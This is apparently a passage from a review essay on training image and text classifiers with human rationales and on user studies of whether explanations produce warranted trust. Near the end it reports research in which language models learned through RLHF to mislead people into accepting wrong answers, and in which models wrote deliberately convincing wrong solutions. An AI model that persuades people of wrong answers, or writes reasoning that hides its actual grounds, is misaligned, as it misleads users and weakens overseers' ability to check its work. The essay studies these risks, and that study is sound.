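### Random regions in visual question answering

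In visual question answering, a network answers questions about pictures, but it can often guess the answer from the question alone. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by changing the common answers to each type of question between training and testing. If most questions beginning "What colour" had the answer "white" in training and "red" in testing, a network that ignored the picture would fail.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 10 points using annotations of important image regions. HINT penalises a network when its input gradients rank the regions differently from people's attention maps. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region has a larger gradient for the correct answer than an important one, or when the region that most influences the correct answer influences a wrong answer more. The gains seemed to show that the networks had begun to use the relevant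 regions.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested this by comparing human importance scores with inverted and random ones. They took UpDn, a standard network already trained on the task, and trained it further with four versions of each method. The first used the human scores, the second inverted them so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important, and the other two used random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives average accuracy on VQA-CP over five runs.

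| Region scores | HINT: training | HINT: test | SCR: training | SCR: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

Irrelevant regions gave results within 0.3 points of relevant ones, and random regions did just as well. For both methods, the differences among the four versions were not statistically significant.

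Accuracy on the training data fell by 8 to 14 points in every version. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses make the network forget the usual answers, which helps on VQA-CP because the usual answers are wrong there. On VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same, all versions lowered validation accuracy, from 64.4% to between 59.1% and 61.5%. A network that had learned to use the right regions should have done well on both datasets. However, these networks were given extra training only on questions with annotations. Applying HINT or SCR to the whole VQAv2 training set raised accuracy slightly, so training on a subset may cause some of the forgetting.

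The researchers then replaced the region scores with a regulariser that uses no image regions at all. With P as the network's scores for all possible answers, A as the correct scores and BCE as binary cross-entropy, the loss is:

L = BCE(P, A) + λ × BCE(P, 0)

The second term pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one. With λ = 1, the scores that minimise this loss are half those that minimise the ordinary loss. Halving every score leaves the highest-scoring answer unchanged, so the term contains no information about which answers are right. Yet it raised test accuracy to 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the data, and to 48.2% when applied to all of it.

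The human scores seem to have changed the networks slightly, but this change did not raise accuracy on VQA-CP. The most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for 29.8% of correct answers with HINT and 19.8% with SCR, both higher than with the placebos. On VQAv2, HINT lost 3.1 points with human scores and 4.1 to 5.0 with placebos.

### A loss for which the marks mattered

The placebo result applies to two particular losses. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) combined four uses of a rationale: sufficiency, uncertainty, invariance and alignment. Dembinsky and colleagues later compared the same four on pictures of clothing. Ying and colleagues shifted the answers between training and test data much as VQA-CP does, but chose their settings on familiar data only.

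The experiments used three datasets. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes with exact masks of the relevant objects. GQA has photographs with boxes around the objects that each question refers to. For VQA-HAT, people used a mouse to sharpen the parts of a blurred photograph that they needed to see. One control trained VisFIS with random marks, and another trained the network to answer with random regions hidden, which needs no annotation. The table gives accuracy on the shifted data for UpDn.

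| | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra loss | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS beat the best method without annotation by 4.7, 3.1 and 1.9 points, while HINT and SCR did not reliably beat that method. VisFIS did worse than ordinary training when it was given random marks, so the content of the marks clearly mattered. The 4.7-point gain is a fairer estimate of their value than the 10.5-point gap between real and random marks on CLEVR-XAI, which is inflated because the random marks lowered accuracy.

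Most of the harm came from the sufficiency loss. With random marks, this loss trains the network to answer from regions that may not contain the answer, and those regions stay the same each time a question appears. Ying and colleagues randomised the marks for one loss at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% for sufficiency, 39.6% for alignment and 41.9% for uncertainty. For invariance, a gradient penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly to 44.2%, so using the annotators' choices gave no benefit here.

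The main result also depends on how the researchers divided the questions. On the division in the table, VisFIS beat ordinary training on CLEVR-XAI by 7.0 points. On three other random divisions, the gain was 2.4 to 3.4 points. With LXMERT, a larger pretrained network, the gain was 1.1 points.

Accuracy improved, but the explanations did not become more credible. The rank correlation between the network's attributions, computed with a non-guided method, and the human marks fell from 0.29 to 0.23. For individual predictions, agreement with the marks was related to accuracy when the explanation was faithful, but almost unrelated when it was unfaithful. Among the most faithful explanations, the network's answer was right about 90% of the time when agreement was highest and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest.

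The researchers also asked whether testing a model's reasons on familiar data could replace testing the model on new data. Across their UpDn models, ordinary accuracy on familiar questions correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on shifted ones. Adding measures such as accuracy on the marked regions alone did not improve the correlation, which was then 0.85. A model can do well on these measures without being any more accurate on new data.

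### Correct answers without the relevant objects

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, argue that a sound answer requires both visual grounding, meaning that the answer depends on the relevant part of the image, and correct reasoning about what is there. Better grounding therefore may not raise accuracy if the reasoning is still poor. Accuracy can also rise without better grounding if the test set lets networks answer correctly without using the relevant objects, so accuracy on such a test cannot show whether they use them.

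They measured grounding on four out-of-distribution test sets, including VQA-CP and two that Ying and colleagues had designed. Depending on the network and the test set, between 64% and 78% of correct answers were poorly grounded. This helps explain why studies of grounding and accuracy had reached such different conclusions.

Reich and Schultz then built a test, GQA-AUG, that is hard to pass without grounding. The networks receive each image as a list of object descriptions. The researchers kept the question but changed the relevant object, for example from a cat to a dog, so a network that ignores the object will probably still answer "cat". Four trained networks scored 40% to 43% on the original questions but 14% to 21% on the altered ones. A rule-based system that looks up the relevant object scored 81%.

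Training on accurate descriptions of the relevant objects raised the four networks' accuracy on the altered questions to between 59% and 64%. This method uses annotation to correct the training inputs and has no explanation loss. The altered questions also use accurate descriptions, so the new training data resembled them more closely than the old data did. On the original questions, which kept the errors of automatic object detection, accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points.

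### Penalties on text classifiers

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) provide the most extensive evidence in favour of explanation losses for text. They trained the language model BigBird on short film reviews (SST) and sentence pairs (e-SNLI), and tested it on other datasets. They combined three ways of computing explanations with six measures of their distance from the rationales, and tuned the networks on familiar data. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over three seeds for ordinary training and three of the 18 combinations. Scores are accuracy for reviews and F1 for sentence pairs.

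| | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 90.7 ± 1.4 | 92.1 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 6.8 | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 46.2 ± 4.4 |
| Attention, absolute error | 93.9 ± 0.9 | 92.2 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.2 | 96.2 ± 2.0 | 76.9 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 3.1 |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 94.1 ± 0.4 | 92.0 ± 0.3 | 94.6 ± 0.3 | 95.5 ± 1.3 | 78.8 ± 1.0 | 52.4 ± 4.5 |
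| Input × gradient, ranking loss | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 89.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 6.4 | 84.5 ± 10.2 | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 55.3 ± 3.6 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that explanation losses have little effect on familiar data but can greatly improve performance on new data. The averages fit this, but fewer bad runs could explain much of the gain on reviews, as they did in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. For example, if two unpenalised networks scored 93.8% and a third scored 82.0%, they would have exactly the average and spread that the table shows for long film reviews.

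The paper describes many of the gains on unfamiliar reviews as significant, and names a one-sided Welch's t-test as its test. But none of the gains on Amazon, Yelp or long film reviews is significant under this test when it is applied to the printed averages and standard deviations. Several of the gradient penalties' gains are significant on MNLI and on e-SNLI, although the paper reports no significant improvement on e-SNLI.

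The best penalty also depends on the task. The ranking loss, which only requires marked words to score higher than unmarked ones, was best on MNLI but worse than no penalty on all three collections of unfamiliar reviews. A developer who does not know what the new data will look like cannot rely on getting the best result in the table.

Another test used contrast sets, in which people edit a text just enough to change its correct label. A network gets credit only if it is right about the original and every edited version. With the attention penalty and absolute error, the score rose from 73.9% to 81.3% on film reviews, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% on sentence pairs. So despite its higher F1 on MNLI, the network was not much better at recognising how small edits change meaning.

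Joshi and colleagues also replaced the individual rationales with general lists of sentiment words, marking every occurrence of a listed word. With input times gradient and absolute error, accuracy was 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, about the same as with individual rationales. The gain therefore did not require people to mark each review. Repeating the test with a random list that covered as many words would show whether the gain required sentiment words.

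### Learning from a few marked images

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, studied image classifiers with very small training sets. They argue that the prediction loss and the explanation loss can pull a network's parameters in opposite directions, so they alternate between two steps:

1. Update the whole network on the labels as usual.
2. Hide everything outside the marked region, compute the network's internal features for this masked image, and train one extra layer to make the features of the full image resemble them.

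The second step changes only the extra layer, which sits just before the final classifying layers. The researchers tested the method on drawings of foxes (triangular heads) and cats (round heads), on triangles that point up or down, and on photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. They trained 30 networks for each setting and added shortcuts to the training images, such as a small square whose position revealed the class. The next table gives accuracy on clean test images, where guessing gives 50%.

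| | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Two steps | Shortcut planted: labels only | Shortcut planted: gradient penalty | Shortcut planted: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, 100 images | 62.1 ± 11.9 | 60.1 ± 12.3 | 79.9 ± 1.9 | 57.0 | 60.1 | 72.7 |
| Fox or cat, 1,000 images | 83.7 ± 11.6 | 81.5 ± 7.0 | 90.3 ± 1.7 | 60.1 | 60.5 | 72.8 |
| Triangles, 100 images | 68.7 ± 17.5 | 64.3 ± 14.8 | 87.4 ± 1.8 | 60.6 | 57.5 | 78.4 |
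| Birds, 60 images | 68.4 ± 18.6 | 74.9 ± 17.7 | 86.0 ± 7.9 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.8 |

The two-step method did best in every row, while the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues clearly helped only with the birds. A further test supports the claim that the networks learned the marked evidence. Tao and Shokri removed the animals' bodies and had the networks classify the heads alone, which were plain triangles and circles. After training on 100 drawings, the two-step networks scored 81.3%, while networks trained only on labels scored 62.3%.

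The masks did not make the networks ignore the planted square. With 1,000 drawings, the square lowered the two-step method's accuracy from 90.3% to 72.8%.

Accuracy varied much less between runs with the two-step method, so part of the improvement comes from fewer failures. The masks may not be the only reason, because a lower learning rate (the size of each training step) can also make training more stable. On the drawings without shortcuts, the two-step networks used a learning rate of 0.001, chosen after trying several values, while the label-only networks used 0.01. A test with random masks and the same learning rate for every method would separate the effect of the masks from that of the learning rate.

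### Shortcuts that replace unlisted evidence

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested when penalties remove a shortcut, using versions of the lasso, ridge and the EYE penalty of Wang and colleagues. They divided the features into causes of the outcome that experts had listed, causes that nobody had listed, and shortcuts. The penalties treat the last two groups alike, because nobody has told them apart. In the linear experiments, the result depended on what the shortcut was correlated with:

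- If it was correlated only with listed causes, all the penalties worked. The model could move the shortcut's weight to the listed causes.
- If it was correlated with unlisted causes, the lasso, ridge and EYE all failed.
- If it was a noisy copy of the outcome itself, the same three failed again.

A small example shows why unlisted causes are a problem. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unlisted causes, u₁ + u₂, and a shortcut *s* happens to equal the same sum in the training data. All three rows below predict the training outcomes perfectly.

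| Weight on u₁ | Weight on u₂ | Weight on s | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The lasso and EYE penalties are lowest when all the weight is on the shortcut, because one weight then replaces two. The ridge penalty is lowest when most of the weight is on the shortcut and the rest is shared among the other features. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the lasso also put all the weight on the shortcut, which made the model more dependent on it.

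A fourth penalty, causal effect regularisation, worked in all three situations. It penalises features more heavily when their estimated effect on the outcome is smaller. But the researchers had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other feature's to 1, which effectively identified the shortcut in advance. The result shows that a penalty works when this information is correct, but not that anyone can obtain it.

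The penalties were less effective in neural networks. When Hong and colleagues applied them to the first layer of a small network, the penalties failed even for a shortcut correlated only with listed causes. One likely reason is that later layers can amplify a small weight in the first layer.

Results on more realistic data also varied. In one test, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its class in training and the opposite class in testing, and a suitable penalty restored good predictions. In another, contradictory sentence pairs always contained a negation word such as "not", and penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on this cue also made the predictions worse. In a third, which predicted how long patients stay in intensive care, the researchers created ten shortcuts from the outcome itself, and the penalties were not very effective at removing them. The researchers counted a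 variable as a known cause if its correlation with the length of stay was above 0.1, so this test did not measure the value of doctors' knowledge.

### Where rationales have helped

Rationales have been most useful when training data were scarce. Tao and Shokri estimate that a label costs 1.2 cents per image and a mask another 3.6 cents, so an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. Their results for foxes and cats show when a mask is worth the extra cost.

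| Images with labels and masks | Accuracy | Cost | Images with labels only | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.0% | $2.40 | 500 | 75.4% | $6.00 |
| 300 | 84.8% | $14.40 | 1,000 | 83.7% | $12.00 |
| 500 | 87.4% | $24.00 | 1,500 | 88.1% | $18.00 |

Masks save money only in the first row, although the paper recommends them more generally. They are still useful when no more examples exist, as with a rare disease. How much data counts as scarce depends on the task. On GQA, VisFIS improved accuracy on shifted data most with between 10,000 and 300,000 training questions. For text, Joshi and colleagues report that time spent on rationales improved performance on new data more than the same time spent on labels.

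A known shortcut also helps, because annotators can mark it directly, as in the decoy experiments of Ross and colleagues. But Tao and Shokri point out that removing a known shortcut from the training data is simpler and works better than penalising it. A penalty is then mainly useful for shortcuts that are hard to remove, such as a colour cast over a whole photograph.

Accurate marks matter most for losses that force the network to use them. Using random marks in only the sufficiency loss removed the entire benefit of VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI. Across the three datasets, the gains from VisFIS were also larger when the marks were more precise, with the largest gains from exact masks and the smallest from mouse movements. The mouse-movement dataset also had the fewest training questions (36,000, compared with 83,000 and 101,000), which may partly explain its smaller gains.

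## Testing whether people trust the model when they should

People may still accept a model's wrong answers after training has improved its explanations, or even the evidence it relies on. There is little evidence about this for the methods described so far. CREX and PEAR were not tested with users, and only one cardiologist gave an opinion on the networks for heart patients. Most of what researchers know comes from experiments in which people used other kinds of models with explanations.

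### Four measures of trust

The simplest measure is a questionnaire. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies and found that some researchers ask people to rate just one statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". The ratings measure an attitude, which is only loosely connected to behaviour. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI support, people who reported more trust followed the AI more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so reported trust accounted for only 18% of the variation in following. They also used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29).

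Researchers can also ask people whether they would recommend a model for use. A hospital choosing software makes a similar decision, but a single judgement of the whole model does not show which of its answers people would accept.

A third measure is how often people follow the model, meaning their final decision matches its answer. The fourth compares how often they follow it when it is right and when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This corresponds to warranted trust.

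The table shows why the other measures cannot replace the fourth. In it, three hypothetical users each decide 100 cases with two possible answers, helped by a model that is right on 70 of them.

| | Follows when the model is right | Follows when it is wrong | Follows overall | User's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 56 of 70 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 80% | 62% |
| User B | 68 of 70 (97%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 80% | 86% |
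| User C | 70 of 70 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) | 100% | 70% |

Users A and B follow the model equally often, but only B can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. User C accepts every answer and is more accurate than A, because the model is right more than half the time. An explanation that made A behave like C would make A follow the model more often and be more accurate, even though A would then notice none of the model's errors.

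The fourth measure needs refining because people also have their own knowledge. A doctor who ignores the model and is right 80% of the time will agree with most of its right answers and few of its wrong ones. To separate this skill from trust in the model, researchers have to record people's answers before showing them the model's, then count how often people switch.

Few studies measure trust this carefully. Raees and Papangelis collected 729 search results, but only 22 studies met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Seven reported that the intervention they tested, such as an explanation, improved appropriate reliance. Five reported a negative effect and six no clear effect.

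Individual experiments are similarly discouraging. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) report in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that people could partly tell when an AI was right, and that adding an explanation made no significant difference to how well they could tell. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples seemed to make predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them accepted more wrong recommendations.

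Getting people to follow a model less often would not necessarily help. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analysed an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People followed the AI more often than was optimal, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance probably came from following it on the wrong questions.

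### Butterflies and chest X-rays

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, varied the credibility and faithfulness of explanations separately and measured how each affected people's willingness to recommend a model. Their participants were 22 computer science students and 22 doctors.

Each participant worked on three tasks:

- For telling male monarch butterflies from females, the researchers taught the students what to look for but not the doctors.
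- For telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, they taught both groups.
- For telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, they taught nobody, so the doctors were the experts.

In each task, participants classified four images themselves. With each image they then saw a heat map and a faithfulness score, and chose one of five responses from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (+2). The heat map highlighted either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant part. The score, which was close to either 0 or 1, represented the share of slightly altered images on which a simple model built from the explanation gives about the same output as the network. The four images covered all four combinations of heat map and score.

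The models were hypothetical. The researchers drew the heat maps by hand, made up the scores and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. They also said that each image came from a different model, so that opinions would not carry over from one image to the next.

The table shows how much each property changed the average response. Bold figures were statistically significant after correction for the study's 36 tests.

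| | Effect of a credible map: high score | Effect of a credible map: low score | Effect of a high score: credible map | Effect of a high score: other map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex: doctors, untaught | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.80** |
| Butterfly sex: students, taught | **1.50** | **1.05** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Butterfly species: both groups, taught | **1.63** and **1.25** | **1.47** and **0.95** | 0.05 and 0.30 | −0.11 and 0.00 |
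| X-rays: students | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays: doctors | **1.81** | **1.11** | 0.82 | 0.11 |

People who knew the subject trusted a model much more when its heat map matched their knowledge. Teaching people about butterflies for a few minutes was enough to produce this effect.

The second column matters most for rationale regularisation. A low faithfulness score means the heat map does not describe the network, so whether the map looks sensible should not affect trust. Yet a credible map still raised experts' trust by 0.95 to 1.47 points. Knowing that the explanation was unfaithful removed only a tenth to two fifths of the map's effect. A penalty that changed only a network's explanations could therefore raise experts' trust, even if the developers published a poor faithfulness score alongside the explanations.

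Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four relevant tests was significant, and the students who judged X-rays barely responded to the score. The score had its largest effect in the table (0.82) on the doctors who judged X-rays with credible maps, although this narrowly missed significance. Some experts may therefore have checked the score once they had seen a map they liked.

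Two details in the paper are inconsistent with its results. It gives the corrected significance threshold as 0.0001, but the results fit a threshold of 0.0014, which is 0.05 divided by 36. It also says that the analysis kept only laypeople who had classified all four images wrongly. Someone guessing would do that once in 16 attempts on average, but the test results for the untaught doctors imply that about 20 of the 22 were kept. The researchers probably used a looser rule or counted "don't know" as wrong.

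The study also did not measure warranted trust, because every model had the same stated accuracy and nobody had to accept or reject a prediction. The results show what makes experts approve of a model, but not whether that approval helps them catch errors.

### Correcting a model's concepts

Some networks give explanations in terms of concepts people already use. A concept bottleneck model first predicts whether concepts such as "plaque" or "scale" appear in a picture of skin, and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts. Users can correct a concept with a slider, which researchers call an intervention, and see whether the diagnosis changes. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these explanations and interventions help people work with the model.

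In their expert study, 12 doctors (consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology) each diagnosed ten images as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of these images. All participants could intervene, but only seven did, on 32 of the 120 cases.

Across all 120 cases, people followed the model's first answer 93 times, but that answer was right only 84 times, so they followed at least nine wrong answers, or 7.5 in every 100 cases. In the 88 cases without an intervention, people agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. The paper doesn't give the model's accuracy for those cases separately, but if it was 70%, as it was across all 120, people followed a wrong answer in at least about 12 of every 100.

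The paper's figures also allow an estimate of the actual number. Let *d* be the number of wrong answers that people followed. With two possible diagnoses, people were right when they followed a right answer (93 − *d* cases) or rejected one of the 36 wrong ones (36 − *d* cases). Their final diagnosis was right in 94 cases, so:

(93 − d) + (36 − d) = 94, which gives d = 17.5

The half shows that some of the printed percentages are inexact, but the result should be close. People followed about 90% of the model's right answers and about half of its wrong ones, so they did distinguish between them. But this may simply reflect their own expertise, because nobody recorded their diagnoses before they saw the model's. The study also had no group that worked without the model, so it cannot show whether the model helped.

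Furby and colleagues argue that interventions brought trust into line with the model's accuracy. In the 32 cases with an intervention, people agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time, which is close to its 70% accuracy. But the similar rates don't show that people agreed with the model when it was right. Someone who followed it on a random 70% of cases would accept 21 wrong answers in every 100 cases and reject 21 right ones. Participants also chose where to intervene, probably in cases where they already doubted the model. People who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who never did.

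Correcting the concepts usually improved their accuracy but not the accuracy of the model's diagnosis. Experts recognised the concepts, but the network didn't combine them as an expert would. Its explanations were therefore credible about which concepts were present, but could mislead people about how the network used them to reach a diagnosis.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from one of two models, which were 99% and 81% accurate on test data. The table compares the groups that saw only the advice with those that also saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of the cards.

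| | Followed the model: advice only | Followed the model: with concepts | Right move: advice only | Right move: with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 79.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate model | 70.4% | 73.9% | 78.1% | 81.4% |

With both models, people followed the advice more often and played better when they saw the concepts. The improvement in play was barely significant (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test, with no correction for the other tests). Both models gave mostly good advice, so at least part of the improvement could come from following it more often, as with user C. Interventions made people agree with the model more but did not significantly improve accuracy.

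### Showing people that sources agree

Consensus methods could reassure users in another way, by telling them that several networks or explanation methods agree. None of the work described here includes a user study of those methods, but Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some people saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. Half of the participants also received written explanations.

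The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was right. People who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more, including when it was wrong. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was right, which improved overall accuracy because most of the advice was good.

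In a real consensus system, agreement usually contains some information. The predictions on which five heart-attack networks agreed were more accurate than a single network's, so users would be partly justified in following them more often. But users would see the same display if the developers had edited the models' predictions until they matched, or had trained a network with PEAR so that its explanations matched. If people respond as they did to the car prices, they will give that agreement just as much weight.

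### Comparing rationale-trained and ordinary models

In at least two studies, people were shown explanations from a model trained with human guidance alongside explanations from an ordinary model. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained two convolutional networks on the film reviews of Zaidan and colleagues. Both networks gave every sentence a weight, but one learned its weights from the human rationales and the other learned them without any annotation. Their accuracy was similar, at 90.0% and 88.5%.

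Online workers saw two copies of a review with its correct label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences that one of the networks weighted most, and the workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. They preferred the rationale-trained network's highlights for 43.5% of the 166 reviews and the ordinary network's for 20.5%, and judged the rest equal. The ordinary network's highlights often described the plot, while the rationale-trained network's expressed an opinion.

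This result shows that training on rationales made explanations more credible to people who had not written the rationales. But the researchers left out the 34 reviews that at least one network classified incorrectly, where a user needs to notice a problem.

Strout and colleagues looked informally at the reviews that both networks got wrong. The rationale-trained network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the ordinary network highlighted more sentences that supported the right one. If the accuracy figures describe the same two networks, there were only about nine such reviews, so the difference may be chance. If the pattern holds more widely, training on rationales could make errors harder to catch, because a reader who saw only the highlights would find the wrong answer well supported.

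The second comparison comes from *Taking a HINT* (2019), which introduced the HINT penalty. In an image-captioning test, 42 workers compared heat maps from a guided and an ordinary network for the same correct caption. They found the guided network more reasonable in 49.9% of 1,000 responses and the ordinary one in 33.1%. The guidance came from existing object outlines, so nobody had marked reasons for the captions. A second test used visual question answering, with guidance from human attention. There, 31% of responses favoured the guided network and 16.5% the ordinary one, and more than half expressed no preference.

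The paper concludes that better grounding makes the model more trustworthy. But Shrestha and colleagues later found that HINT raised accuracy just as much when it guided the network to irrelevant regions. People may therefore have preferred the guided network because of heat maps that had little to do with its higher accuracy.

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), a smaller study, asked 17 students about the reliability of a simulated classifier that they watched learn from labels. It did not compare two training methods. The share who thought the classifier's predictions were correct rose from 65% without explanations to 77% with correct ones, a difference of two students.

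None of these studies measured how well people made decisions with the models' help. No published experiment appears to have tested whether users are better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones with a rationale-trained model than with an ordinary one.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write explanations in ordinary sentences, which people tend to find convincing. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which written explanations supporting an AI's answers led people to accept too many wrong answers. Readers often believed plausible text without checking its accuracy or logic.

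Training can make people better or worse at judging when to trust a model. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write solutions to school maths problems that a smaller model could check. They also trained it to write convincing wrong solutions when told to, which gave the smaller model practice at finding errors. As training continued, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions meant to be correct, but worse at judging the deliberately wrong ones.

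Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models rewarded for answers people were likely to approve of. The models got better at convincing people but not at the tasks. After the training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. An explanation loss carries a similar risk, since it also rewards a model for meeting people's expectations. Some developers leave a model's reasoning text out of the reward, because rewarding acceptable-looking reasoning can teach a model to write it while still deciding on other grounds.

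Approval is not the only way to judge a written explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

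gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%.

Much of this benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, the gain was still 88% to 95% as large. Any sensible argument for an answer seems to help an observer guess related answers. The remaining 5% to 12% of the gain suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

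Some explanations misled the observers. Every observer predicted wrongly after reading the explanation in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

All the observers were language models, so the study does not show whether people would gain as much. Predicting a model's answer is also different from knowing whether to accept it. A doctor might learn from an explanation that the model always treats high cholesterol as a sign of heart disease, and use that to predict its answers. To notice the wrong ones, the doctor would also have to know when cholesterol is misleading.

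### A test of warranted trust

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run. It needs a task that people find difficult, because they can label film reviews without help. The skin photographs used by Rieger and colleagues, in which coloured patches appear only beside benign growths, would suit trainee dermatologists.

1. Train three networks on the same photographs: an ordinary one, one with a penalty on the patches, and one with a placebo penalty on random regions. Test directly how much each relies on the patches.
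2. Choose 40 photographs on which all three networks give the same answer, 28 of them right and 12 wrong. Accuracy then cannot influence the comparison. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), a study with 327 people, accuracy affected trust more than anything else did.
3. Make a second set with planted errors, by editing a patch into photographs of cancers. A network that relies on patches will call these benign. Add other photographs until every network is right equally often across the set.
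4. Assign each person to one network at random, and have some people see its answers without explanations. Tell everyone the network's overall accuracy, but not which answers are right.
5. For each photograph, record the person's own diagnosis first, then show the network's answer and record the final diagnosis. Pay people for correct final diagnoses, so that mistakes cost them something.

The main score uses cases where a person's first diagnosis differs from the network's. With two possible diagnoses, switching is correct exactly when the network is right. The score is the switching rate when the network is right minus the rate when it is wrong. A second score follows *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which measures an explanation's practical value as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it.

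The networks give identical answers on the first set of photographs, so this set tests only the explanations. If people who see the penalised network's explanations switch to its answer more often, whether it is right or wrong, the penalty has only made the network more persuasive. If the placebo network does equally well, any improvement did not come from the annotators' knowledge. The second set tests the model and its explanations together. A heat map centred on the patch should lead people to reject the ordinary network's answer. If the penalised network still uses the patch but its heat map shows only the growth, people will miss the error more often.

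The experiment has to be fairly large. With 100 people in each group, and following rates that vary between people by about 20 percentage points, a gap of less than about 7 points in how often two groups follow the 12 wrong answers could easily be chance. Trainee dermatologists are hard to recruit in such numbers, so a smaller study could have each person work with all three networks in random order, on different photographs, which removes much of the variation between people. They would need to be told whenever the network changed, or their experience with one would affect how far they trusted the next.
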